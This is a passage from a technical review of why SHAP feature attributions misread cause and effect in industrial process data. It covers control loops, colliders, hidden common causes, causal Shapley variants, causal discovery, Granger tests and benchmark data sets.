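Curved relations can help distinguish cause from effect for a similar reason. If Y is a curved function of X plus independent noise, predicting X from Y usually leaves errors that depend on Y. But a badly fitted curve for predicting Y from X also leaves errors that depend on X, so a poor model can make the true cause look like the effect.

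Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that linear, normal data also reveal the causal direction if all the noise terms have the same variance. In a chain with equal noise, the first variable varies least because it inherits no variation from the others. Neither plant A nor plant B meets this condition. An engineer who assumed equal noise variances anyway would put X first in both plants because it has the smallest variance, which is correct only for plant A. Changing the units of one sensor can also break the assumption without changing anything in the plant. The proof extends to unequal noise if the ratios of the variances are known, but the engineer would have to get those ratios from somewhere other than the data.

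An experiment avoids all these assumptions. Ni shows that randomising the middle variable, Y, separates the three graphs. Only Z would respond in plant A, only X in plant B, and both in the third plant. Nobody can set Y, the water content of methanol, directly, but the engineer can change X and then Z. If Y responds to X, the plant is A; if Y responds to Z, it is B; and if Y responds to neither, X and Z are both consequences of Y.

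### Causes that nobody measured

An attribution can only divide the prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the feed to plant A becomes much more watery. Nobody measures the feed, and everything else stays average, so X = 0, e = 2 and u = 0. The water content Y rises to 2, the thermometer Z also reads 2, and the soft sensor predicts 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 2 = 1.6. The marginal SHAP value is 0 for X and 1.6 for Z, so the thermometer gets all of the predicted rise. The feed caused the rise but gets no attribution because it has no column in the data. The conditional SHAP values are similar, at 1.69 for Z and −0.09 for X.

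The chart is still useful to an engineer who already knows that Z is a thermometer. A high Z with an average X suggests that the disturbance came from somewhere other than the draw-off rate. But the engineer can't learn from the chart that Z is a symptom, because in plant B the same chart would point to the actual cause.

An unmeasured common cause can do more damage, because it can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose the quality of a raw material, H, affects both X and Y, and that X has an effect b on Y. Ni gives the coefficient that a regression of Y on X will find:

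b + λ_X · λ_Y · Var(H) / Var(X)

where λ_X and λ_Y are the effects of H on X and Y. If b is −0.25, both λs are 1, H has a variance of 1 and X a variance of 2, the regression finds −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. Raising X lowers the KPI, but the model learns that high X goes with a high KPI, and the attribution faithfully reproduces this. With normal noise, a stronger common cause and a weaker effect can produce the same data, so the records give no hint that anything is wrong.

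### Control loops reverse signs

Automatic control produces the same kind of reversal. Let y be the distance of a temperature from its set point, m the position of a valve relative to normal, and d a disturbance. The process adds them up, and the controller moves the valve against the error:

- y = d + m
- m = −9y

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = d − 9y, so y = d/10 and m = −0.9d. A disturbance of 10 makes the controller close the valve by 9, and the temperature ends up 1 above its set point. At every moment in the records, y = −m/9.

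A model that predicts the temperature from the valve will therefore learn a slope of −1/9 and fit perfectly. When the valve is at −9, its attribution is a temperature rise of 1, as if closing the valve heated the process. But if an operator switches the controller to manual and opens the valve by one unit, the temperature rises by one unit. In Kennaway's simulated loop, the controller kept adjusting until the error was gone, which hid the valve's effect almost completely. The simpler controller here leaves a small error, always opposite in sign to the valve's movement.

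Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* shows that, in general, when only disturbances move the loop, a standard estimate of the valve's effect approaches minus one divided by the strength of the controller. In this example that value is −1/9, which depends only on the controller and gives no information about the process.

Measuring the disturbance doesn't solve the problem in this example. The formulas y = d/10, y = −m/9 and y = d + m all fit every row exactly, but their coefficients for the valve are 0, −1/9 and 1. Only the last coefficient describes the valve's effect correctly, and there is no way to tell that from the data.

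Engineers have encountered this in practice. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) recounts an example from the control engineer John MacGregor, in which data from a distillation column under automatic control showed high reflux associated with low purity, as in the methanol column. The guide recommends checking the historian for the tags that record whether each loop was on automatic or manual. If the history contains too little variation, it also recommends a step test, in which operators deliberately move a setting.

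A test signal can also recover the effect while the controller keeps running. If engineers add a small random signal c to the valve, then m = −9y + c, and solving the equations again gives y = (d + c)/10 and m = (c − 9d)/10. If c and d have the same variance, an ordinary regression of y on m still gives a slope of about −0.10. But the covariance of y with c divided by the covariance of m with c is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, which is the true effect. This works because c is an instrumental variable, meaning that it moves the valve, is unrelated to the disturbance, and affects the temperature only through the valve. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal in this way to remove the bias from data collected under feedback. The calculation needs the record of c, which an attribution computed from y and m alone does not use.

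### The Markov boundary

Good prediction models tend to include consequences because a target's Markov boundary includes its direct effects. The boundary is the smallest set of variables that contains all the information about the target, so no other reading can improve a model that already has them. In a causal graph, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. This assumes that the graph accounts for every independence in the data, so that no two causal influences cancel exactly.

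Perfect feature selection would therefore keep some consequences and drop causes that act only through other measured variables. In both plants A and B, the boundary of Y consists of X and Z. Finding the boundary narrows down the candidates but doesn't show which are causes and which are consequences.

Shapley values also do not reliably pick out the boundary. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, constructed an example with three independent causes and a target equal to their sum plus noise. Another variable, S, is the same sum plus its own noise. The causes and both noise terms each have a variance of 4. S is an effect of the same three causes, as a second quality measurement on the same product might be, but is neither a cause nor a consequence of the target.

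The value of a set of variables is the R² of a linear regression of the target on that set. Each cause alone explains a quarter of the target's variance, but S alone explains 9/16 because it reflects all three causes. S adds 9/16 when it is added first, 1/3 when one cause is already in the regression, 1/8 when two are, and nothing when all three are. Its attribution is the average of these four numbers, 0.255, while each true cause gets only 0.165. An engineer who used this ranking to choose a variable to adjust would start with S, which has no effect on the target.

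Their values come from a regression refitted for every subset, which SHAP software normally does not do. If we fit a single linear model to all four variables with plenty of data, S gets a coefficient of zero and therefore a marginal SHAP value of zero. Its conditional SHAP value would still be nonzero, because knowing S changes the expected values of the causes. Z in plant A is a harder case because it belongs to the Markov boundary, so even the ideal model uses it. It ranks first by marginal SHAP value too.

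In another of their examples, a distant cause that acts only through two direct causes gets 0.219, more than the two direct causes combined, which get 0.090 each. This ranking is less harmful because changing the distant cause would change the target. Ma and Tourani also proved that a direct cause or direct effect always adds information about the target, whatever else is already known. A variable that adds nothing to some subset is therefore not directly connected to the target. So the separate terms in the Shapley formula contain information about which variables are neighbours in the graph, but not about which way the arrows point, and adding up the terms loses much of that information. Ma and Tourani describe their examples as proofs of what can happen, and leave open how often it happens in real data.

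### Features that matter only because of a consequence

Including a consequence in a model can also distort the attributions of other features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a simulated blood test. A patient should fast before a glucose measurement but eats breakfast anyway. The measured glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest. One breakfast has no influence on whether someone has diabetes, and in the simulation the two are independent. Yet the Shapley values show that more carbohydrates make diabetes less likely.

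The reason is that a high-carbohydrate breakfast can explain a high glucose reading without diabetes. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A patient with a glucose of 130 then has a 97% chance of diabetes if breakfast had a carbohydrate value of 30, 21% if it was 60, and 0.2% if it was 90. The model is right to use breakfast this way and would predict worse without it, but it is a mistake to read the attribution as breakfast's effect on diabetes.

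Glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Two independent causes of a collider become associated once we know the collider's value, an effect called collider bias. Breakfast is a suppressor variable, a feature that helps by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

Suppressors are common in industrial plants. The boiling temperature at the top of a column depends on both composition and pressure, so engineers often predict composition from a pressure-compensated temperature. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pressure does not affect the water content, that both have a variance of 1, and that the thermometer reads their sum. The pressure alone then cannot help predict the water content. But water content = temperature − pressure exactly, so the best model gives the pressure a coefficient of −1. Its average absolute marginal SHAP value is about 71% of the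 thermometer's. An engineer might conclude that higher pressure makes drier methanol, even though the model uses the pressure only to correct the temperature reading.

Switching from conditional to marginal values does not remove this effect, because the fitted formula already contains the minus sign. The bias can also flip the sign of a real cause's attribution. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and, on its own, predicts a higher risk. It also affects two blood-sugar measurements that respond to diabetes. When those measurements are added to the model, the Shapley values for body mass index turn negative. Both medical examples are artificial, but Martin and Haufe found a similar shift in real measurements of proteins in cells, where one protein's slightly positive association with the target became mixed or negative. Their remedy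 requires a causal graph. They argue that no purely observational approach is likely to eliminate the bias, because the data generally do not determine the graph.

### The warning in SHAP's documentation

The SHAP library's documentation warns against interpreting SHAP values as causal effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, trained a model on eight features to predict who would renew, and compared the SHAP values with the true effects known from the simulation.

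The three top-ranked features were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported. All three were misleading:

- Larger discounts appeared to reduce renewals, although their true effect was slightly positive. The sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who needed the product least.
- Advertising appeared to increase renewals but had no effect. It was correlated with usage and recent upgrades, which did matter, and the model used it as a convenient summary of them.
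- Reporting bugs also appeared to increase renewals. The report itself had no effect and the bugs had a negative one, but customers who needed the product reported more of them.

The SHAP values did match the true effect of the regional economy, which varied independently of everything else that affected renewal.

Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one feature. It predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The method worked for advertising, where it found no evidence of an effect. It failed for the discount, giving a large negative estimate, because the data did not include the customer's need for the product.

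None of the eight features in their simulation is a consequence of renewal, so it leaves out the main difficulty in a plant. If we apply double machine learning to the thermometer in plant A, with X as the other feature, the leftover part of Z is e + u and the leftover part of Y is e. The slope between them is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so the method estimates a strong effect for a sensor that has none. It adjusts for measured common causes but assumes that the feature affects the outcome, rather than the reverse.

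For the same reason, one piece of their advice does not apply to process data. They suggest that when in doubt, it is generally safer to include a feature as a control, because a needless control tends to hide or split real effects, while a missing one tends to create false ones. That holds for their customers, but in process data, including a collider such as the glucose reading or the top thermometer as a control can create a false effect.

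### When a causal reading is justified

Sarpong and Commey collected causal misreadings of attributions from published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. This is wrong even as a description of the model. Suppose the model is 0.2X + 0.8Z, and X is 3 with an average of 0. The marginal SHAP value of X is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, because it depends on how far X is from its average, but one more unit of X adds only 0.2 to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that reading an attribution as a causal effect on the world requires a separate, explicit causal model.

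The conditions are easiest to state for a partial dependence plot, a curve that shows the average prediction as one feature takes different values while the others keep their distribution from the data. Each point on the curve is the marginal value function with a single known feature. As *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports, the curve gives the causal effect of the feature on the target if the other features meet the back-door criterion. This requires two things of them:

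- The feature of interest must not affect any of them.
- Together they must block every path that connects the feature to the target through an arrow pointing into the feature, as a common cause does.

The model must also be a good estimate of the average target for given readings, including combinations that the data rarely contain.

Plant A fails the first condition when the model includes Z, the thermometer reading, because X affects Z through Y. The curve for X then has a slope of 0.2. If the engineer leaves out Z, the best model is simply X, the curve has a slope of 1, and the attribution matches the true effect, but the soft sensor's R² falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A plant may therefore need one model for estimating the KPI and another for deciding what to adjust. To build the second one, the engineer must already know which sensors are consequences.

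Experimental data make a causal reading much safer, and Dillon and colleagues treat them as the main exception to their warning, but the benefit depends on which variables the experiment changes. If operators in plant A vary the draw-off rate X at random, with the same spread as before, the data will look no different, because nothing else was influencing X. A model that includes the thermometer will still be 0.2X + 0.8Z, and the thermometer will still rank first. Its coefficient falls to zero, and that of X rises to one, only if the experimenters also set Z at random, for example by heating the probe so that its reading no longer depends on the methanol. If they randomise only X, then to find its effect they have to compare the KPI directly across the settings of X, or keep every sensor that responds to X out of the model.

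## Attributions that use a causal graph, and where the graph comes from

Plants A and B produce the same records and the same soft sensor, so telling them apart requires other information. Several variants of the Shapley value get this information from a causal graph. They differ in where the graph enters the formula and in whether they explain the soft sensor's prediction or the KPI itself.

### Four ways to use the graph

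In plant A, the draw-off rate X affects the water content Y, and Y affects the thermometer reading Z. The soft sensor is 0.2X + 0.8Z, and the current values are again X = 1 and Z = 1.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but change the orders in which the features arrive:

φⱼ = Σ w(π) · [ v(j and all features before it in π) − v(all features before j in π) ]

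The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. The version that favours root causes gives equal weight to every order that puts all known causes before their effects, and zero weight to all other orders. In plant A, only the order X then Z gets any weight. Knowing that X is 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1, because the expected Z is then also 1. Learning next that Z is 1 adds nothing, so X gets an attribution of 1 and Z gets 0.

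The user needs to know only part of the graph. Frye and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because sex helps to predict features such as occupation and working hours. In a plant, the user might put raw-material measurements before reactor temperatures. The shapr package accepts such partial orders, according to Jullum and colleagues.

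One drawback of the method is that it gives up Shapley's symmetry property. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent switches is on. When the output is 1, the ordinary Shapley values are 0.25 for each switch. If the user declares that the first switch comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, even if the first switch has no effect on the second.

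Their own causal Shapley values keep all the orders and put the graph into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting a feature from outside changes the features downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. Setting X to 1 raises the expected Z to 1, so v(X) = 1. Setting Z to 1, for example by heating the thermometer's probe, leaves X at its average of 0, so v(Z) = 0.8. With v(∅) = 0 and v(X,Z) = 1, the causal Shapley values are

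- X: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6
- Z: ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4

The method also splits each value into a direct and an indirect part. X gets 0.2 directly, because it is an input to the model, and 0.4 indirectly, because it affects Z. Marginal Shapley values contain only the direct part, which is why X got 0.2 in the original example.

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the prediction by the real outcome. Their do-Shapley values use

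v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting X to 1 gives an expected water content of 1, whether or not someone also sets Z. Setting Z alone leaves it at 0, so X gets an attribution of 1 and Z gets 0. The original method requires the outcome to come last in the causal order, which rules out a thermometer that responds to the outcome. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) cover this case in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, where they prove that any variable with no causal path to the outcome has a do-Shapley value of zero.

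The cc-Shapley values of Martin and Haufe treat a feature differently from its context, meaning the other features in the coalition. They observe the feature itself but set the context from outside:

φⱼ = Σ weight(S) · ( E[ Y | Xⱼ = xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ] )

where weight(S) is the usual Shapley weight. Observing X = 1 raises the expected water content by 1, both on its own and after someone has set Z, so X gets 1. Observing Z = 1 on its own raises it by 2 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 0.89. If someone has already set X to 1, a thermometer reading of 1 is exactly what we would expect and adds nothing. Z gets the average, 0.44.

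The table gives these values. Its last two columns give the average absolute values over all of plant A's records, which determine the ranking an engineer would see.

| Method | What it explains | X, at X = 1, Z = 1 | Z, at X = 1, Z = 1 | X, average size | Z, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | prediction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Causal | prediction | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
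| do-Shapley | water content | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | water content | 1 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The cc-Shapley values at this reading add up to 1.44. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the feature and its context differently removes collider bias.

### Explaining the prediction and explaining the outcome

All four methods had the right graph, yet two of them rank the thermometer first. The causal Shapley values do so because they explain the prediction, which the soft sensor computes from X and Z. Both variables therefore cause the prediction, whatever their relation to the water content. If someone heats the probe until Z rises by 1, the estimate rises by 0.8 but the methanol stays the same. Giving Z some credit is therefore correct if the engineer wants to know what moved the estimate, but misleading if the question is what to adjust.

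The asymmetric and do-Shapley values agree at X = 1, Z = 1 only because Z equals the value predicted from X. In general, the asymmetric value of Z is 0.8(Z − X). When the feed became more watery in the earlier example, the readings were X = 0 and Z = 2, and the soft sensor predicted a rise of 1.6. The asymmetric and causal values both assign all of this rise to the thermometer. The do-Shapley values are zero for both features, since neither the draw-off rate nor the thermometer made the methanol wetter. The change came from the feed, which isn't in the graph.

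Zeros like these can be unhelpful to someone making a diagnosis. In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, where glucose depends on both diabetes and breakfast, do-Shapley gives both breakfast and glucose zero. Neither causes diabetes, but a doctor still wants to know that the glucose reading reveals it. The causal Shapley values repeat the original mistake of making a large breakfast appear to lower the chance of diabetes. The cc-Shapley values give glucose a positive relevance and breakfast none. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no association with the target, according to the graph, always gets a cc-Shapley value of zero, so the pressure in the pressure-compensated thermometer example would get zero. But a consequence can still get a high cc-Shapley value, as Z does in plant A.

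If we give the same methods the graph of plant B, in which Z affects Y and Y affects X, the results change even though the records, the model and the reading stay the same. The do-Shapley values become 0 for X and 0.89 for Z, and the causal Shapley values become 0.16 and 0.84. In the third plant, where X and Z both respond to Y, the do-Shapley values are zero for both. So the graph alone determines which of the two variables is worth adjusting, and the records determine only by how much. A wrong graph produces a wrong recommendation, and the precision of the values does not reveal the error.

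Even the right graph may not be enough if it contains hidden common causes. Computing do-Shapley values from ordinary records requires the effect of every intervention to be identifiable, meaning that it can be worked out from those records. Jung and colleagues prove that this holds if no variable is linked to anything it directly affects by a hidden common cause or a chain of them. Unrecorded raw-material quality that affects both a temperature setting and the KPI would break this condition.

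### Faster computation, edges and single events

The do-Shapley value was hard to use on large graphs because each coalition needed its own formula and fitted models. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single simulator that follows the graph, then carry out every intervention in it.

In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) avoid repeating interventions that have the same effect. If three upstream variables affect the KPI only through a reactor temperature, setting them makes no difference once the temperature is set. The algorithm evaluates each distinct case once, and its running time is proportional to the number of distinct cases. With 30 features, that number can be as low as 30 or higher than a billion, depending on the graph. They also prove that checking identifiability for each variable on its own is sufficient, so the user can find out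 before training anything whether the calculation is possible.

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) assigns credit to the arrows of the graph. Its example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season influences the rain and the sprinkler, which make the pavement wet. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit because the model doesn't use it directly, while asymmetric Shapley values give it all of the credit. Credit on each arrow shows where the influence starts and which route it takes.

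Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that this method ignores the part of an intermediate variable that its causes don't explain. For instance, a reactor temperature may depend on the feed temperature but also vary for other reasons. They also criticise asymmetric values because a cause is always added before its effects, so it gets no credit for its interactions with them. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on individual arrows in the graph to capture both contributions. Like Shapley Flow, it mainly explains a model's output, so a thermometer reading used as a model input keeps an arrow into the prediction.

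In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) address the explanation of single events. In their example, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without looking at her score. SHAP divides the responsibility about equally between her sex and her credit, although only her sex played a role. They argue that causal Shapley values can also conflict with the causal structure. Their method holds some variables at their actual values while changing others, so the explanation leaves out a check that never happened. The same problem would arise in a plant that rejects a batch for moisture before anyone tests its purity. The method needs a complete probabilistic model of the process, which is more than a graph.

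### Diagrams, engineers and language models as sources

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves, sensors and controllers, including which sensor each controller reads and which valve it moves. An engineer can use it to rule out influences between unconnected parts of the plant. The diagram is less useful for deciding which way the remaining arrows in the causal graph should point. In the earlier tank example, the outflow was a consequence of the level under one control scheme and a cause of it under another, though the pipes were the same. A diagram also doesn't show which loops operators have switched to manual, or that they reduce the draw-off when they expect watery feed.

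Göbler, Windisch and colleagues (2023) show most clearly, in *causalAssembly*, how much engineers know about a real line. They studied an assembly line where machines press parts into a housing and then deform the surrounding material to fix them in place. The data covered 98 measurements on 15,581 parts, from ten processes in five stations. They studied the physics with specialists and could draw what they consider a complete and correct graph for each process, but not for the influences of one process on another. More than 3,600 pairs of measurements come from different stations, so the engineers' knowledge did not cover most of the possible arrows.

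They filled the gap by using the order of production. A part goes through the processes in a fixed sequence, so a later process cannot affect an earlier measurement of the same part. They drew every arrow between processes that this order allowed, then used regressions to remove those that did not help predict the later measurement. The order set the direction of each arrow, so the regressions were needed only to determine whether it exists. This works because parts on the line only move forward. A chemical plant with recycle streams has no such order of stages, although there is still an order in time.

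Language models could speed up reading diagrams, manuals and sensor descriptions. They can suggest arrows, but like human readers, they are limited if the documents don't describe how operators ran the plant. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026) describes a system whose developers supplied the graph, which links possible fault locations in a car to the signals they affect. A program compared each faulty recording with a healthy one, and a language model ranked the possible locations using the differences, the graph and similar past cases. Its first choice was right in 90% of cases for a petrol engine and 94% for an electric vehicle. These results came from test benches with a fixed list of possible faults and a matching healthy run for each recording, which a process plant rarely has.

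### Searching for the graph by testing independence

If nobody can draw the graph, an algorithm can try to infer it from the data. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, does this in two phases.

1. It starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between two variables if they are independent, or if they become independent once the values of some other variables are known. It first tries no other variables, then one, then two, and so on.
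2. It looks for two unconnected variables that both have a line to a third. If the third was not among the variables that made them independent, both lines become arrows pointing into it. A few further rules then direct other lines where one direction would contradict the tests.

In plant A, X and Z become independent once Y is known, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Because conditioning on Y made them independent, the second phase adds no arrows. The result is the undirected graph X – Y – Z, which is compatible with plant A, plant B and the third plant.

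One more sensor can resolve this. Suppose plant A also measures the water in the feed, F, which affects Y. X and F are independent without knowing Y, so the algorithm draws X → Y ← F. It can then direct the line between Y and Z. If Z affected Y, X and Z would also be independent without knowing Y, but they aren't. The arrow must therefore run from Y to Z, which makes the thermometer a consequence. This fails if the operators reduce the draw-off whenever the feed is watery. X and F are then dependent, so the line between them stays and none of the lines gets an arrow.

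The algorithm assumes that the graph has no cycles, that there are no hidden common causes, and that variables are independent only when the graph requires it. A good controller breaks the last assumption. In Kennaway's simulated loop, the controller's output and the controlled variable would probably appear independent in a test, and the algorithm would then remove the line between them. A recycle stream breaks the first assumption by creating a cycle, unless the graph has a separate node for each variable at each moment.

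Measurement error causes the opposite mistake, leaving lines in the graph that should be removed. If the laboratory measures Y in plant A with an error variance of 0.5, a correlation of about 0.32 remains between X and Z even after accounting for the laboratory value. Even with only 181 laboratory results, the number the Slovnaft refinery had, a standard test would detect this correlation and wrongly keep the line between draw-off rate and thermometer.

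Ng and colleagues use the PC algorithm to supply the graph for their attribution method, Causal SHAP. When the graph has undirected lines, they calculate a feature's effect for each compatible graph and combine the results into an estimated total effect Wᵢ. They then compute Shapley values with an interventional value function like that of Heskes and colleagues, multiply each one by the feature's share of the total effects, and rescale:

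- γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|
- φᵢ = γᵢ · (causal Shapley value of i) · c

where c is the factor that makes the values add up to the prediction minus its average. A feature with no causal path to the target gets zero. With the right graph for plant A, Z would get zero and X would get 1. But the algorithm finds only X – Y – Z. Across the three compatible plants, the effect of X is 1, 0 and 0, and that of Z is 0, 0.89 and 0. If we simply average them, the weights are 0.53 for X and 0.47 for Z, and the method has learned almost nothing about which one to adjust.

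The rescaling can also go wrong when contributions have different signs. Suppose two features have causal Shapley values of 2 and −1, and weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The weighted values are 0.5 and −0.75, which add up to −0.25 instead of 1. The factor c is therefore −4, which flips both signs and gives final values of −2 and 3.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Plant records also have time stamps, which the PC algorithm in its basic form ignores. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test in 1969 that uses them. To test whether x influences y, an analyst fits two regressions:

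- y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₖy(t−k) + error
- y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₖy(t−k) + b₁x(t−1) + … + bₖx(t−k) + error

A Granger test compares two models that predict y, one from y's own past and the other from the past of both y and x. If the second model's error is lower by clearly more than chance would explain, x "Granger-causes" y. The analyst then swaps x and y to test the other direction. Both models include the predicted variable's own past because process variables change slowly. A consequence of this morning's purity will correlate with this afternoon's purity because purity persists, but it adds little to the prediction once the model includes this morning's purity.

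The test assumes that the relations are linear and stable, that the data are sampled often enough to show the delay, and that the regression includes every common cause. If an unmeasured change in the feed reaches one sensor after two minutes and another after ten, the first sensor's past readings help predict the second's, and the test result wrongly indicates that the first variable influences the second.

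A control loop can hide real influences completely. Suppose a temperature y responds to a valve m, and a controller moves the valve in proportion to the temperature's deviation from its set point:

- y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + 0.1m(t−1) + e(t)
- m(t) = −4y(t)

The valve's past position is always −4 times the past temperature, so adding either one to a regression that already contains the other changes nothing. The test therefore detects no influence in either direction, although the valve and the temperature affect each other. Frequent set-point changes or a small injected test signal would break the exact link between the two and make the influences detectable.

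Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, does not require linear relations. It measures how much the uncertainty about the next value of y falls when we know the present x as well as the present y:

T(x → y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) · log₂ [ p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here y′ is the next value of y, and the sum runs over all combinations of values. An analyst divides the readings into bins, counts the combinations, calculates T in both directions, and compares the results with those from shuffled data. If x is a series of coin tosses and y copies it one step later, T(x → y) is 1 bit and T(y → x) is 0. When the data are normally distributed and linearly related, transfer entropy is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances in Granger's test, so the two methods agree.

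Transfer entropy's greater flexibility requires more data. With ten bins per reading and two past values of each variable, there are 100,000 possible combinations, so a year of one-minute records provides only about five rows per combination. Transfer entropy also shares the other weaknesses of Granger's test. It is zero in both directions for the valve and temperature above, and hidden common causes make its values misleading.

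Recycle streams are less of a problem for these two methods than for the PC algorithm, because they can report influences in both directions. But if material takes an hour to come back and the regression covers only the last 20 minutes, it will miss the return path. If the regression covers the full hour, it may correctly show that every stage influences every other, which gives an engineer little help in choosing what to adjust.

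### What the order of events can settle

An effect cannot come before its cause, so the order of events can distinguish plant A from plant B if only one of the two variables influences the other, the records are frequent and the time stamps are right. Delays are visible when a change takes minutes to travel and the historian stores a value every few seconds. If the historian stores hourly averages, cause and effect end up in the same row and the order is lost.

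Slow instruments can make an effect appear before its cause in the data, just as late laboratory time stamps can. Suppose the thermometer in the methanol column responds to purity within a minute, but an analyser reports the purity 20 minutes late. Past thermometer readings then improve the prediction of the analyser's next value, because they reflect purity that the analyser has not yet reported, so Granger's test will classify the thermometer reading as a cause. The engineer can correct this by moving each analysis back to when the sample left the process, if someone recorded that time.

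Measurement error can have a similar effect even without a delay. If the target's own record is noisy, a consequence provides a second measurement of the target's past and so helps predict its future.

In batch plants, one variable can influence another without any visible delay. Ziletti distinguishes effects within a batch, such as pressure following temperature a few minutes later, from effects between properties of whole batches. A larger charge of raw material may lead to a higher temperature peak. Each batch provides only one value for each property, so an analyst has to compare batches, and the minute-by-minute record doesn't show which property influences the other. The recipe also makes many variables move together when a new phase begins. The engineer's knowledge that operators weigh the charge before heating it is better evidence of the direction than any test.

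### Accuracy on processes with a known graph

To measure the accuracy of a discovery method, researchers need a process whose graph they already know. Ziletti lists several industrial data sets, including one from the cooling plant of the European Spallation Source, a neutron source in Sweden. *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (2023), which presents the plant's data, points out that experts on an engineered system often know at least part of its causal structure.

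| Data set | Process | Source of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| CIPCaD-Bench | simulated Tennessee Eastman process and a real food-processing line | experts |
| European Spallation Source | real cooling plant | experts, between subsystems |
| caus-RCA | recordings from a lathe | experts |
| causalAssembly | data generated from a model of a real assembly line | engineers, production order and regression |
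| Ziletti's benchmark | simulated batch plants | known exactly |

An expert graph may contain errors, and if it connects subsystems rather than individual sensors, a good score against it can't show whether a method found the right sensor. The causalAssembly data follow their graph exactly because Göbler and colleagues generated them from it, and they contain no hidden common causes. A method can therefore do well on them and still fail on data from the real production line.

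What counts as a correct answer also matters. Ziletti asks each method for the direct causes of one target and counts indirect causes as wrong. An engineer might be satisfied with an indirect cause, since adjusting it would change the target. On the other hand, when a controller is on, the benchmark leaves two difficult variables out of the candidates: the valve the controller moves and the disturbance it cancels.

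Ziletti tested eight methods, from simple measures of association to estimates of causal effects. All of them performed worse as difficulties such as control loops, hidden common causes and downstream measurements combined, and each failed in ways predictable from its assumptions. Even without these difficulties, a direct cause can be hard to find. For example, if quality is best at one temperature and falls on both sides of it, temperature has almost no correlation with quality.

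Higher scores in the general literature often come from easier data. Göbler and colleagues report that in many common simulations the variance grows along the causal chain, so sorting the variables by variance nearly recovers the causal order. Several newer algorithms may have benefited from this without their designers intending it. Sorting by variance is unreliable on plant data, as it was for plants A and B. Göbler and colleagues also describe the results of discovery methods on real data as "often sobering" when experts assess them.

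Figures from process simulations can also be hard to interpret because they are relative to other methods. Ouarrad and colleagues cite CASCN, a neural network that searches for causal links in the Tennessee Eastman process. Compared with standard methods, it raised the share of true links found by 23.10% and cut the false-positive rate by 60.82%. An engineer can't work out from these figures how many of the reported links are right. If a search reports 50 links and 15 are wrong, cutting the wrong ones by 60% still leaves six, and the engineer doesn't know which ones they are.

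## Tests on simulated plants where the true fault is known

Researchers choose the fault in a simulated plant, so they can check whether an attribution points to it. Process engineers used attributions long before SHAP, in charts called contribution plots. Tests of these charts revealed a problem that Shapley values can also have.

### Contribution plots and smearing

Since the early 1990s, plants have used statistical models of normal operation that raise an alarm when new readings don't fit. The usual model is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a few combinations of readings that account for most of the normal variation. Each reading is first converted to standard deviations from its mean. The model then splits a new set of readings x into a part x̂ that the combinations can reproduce and a residual x̃ = x − x̂. The alarm goes off when the squared prediction error is too large:

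SPE = x̃₁² + x̃₂² + … + x̃ₙ²

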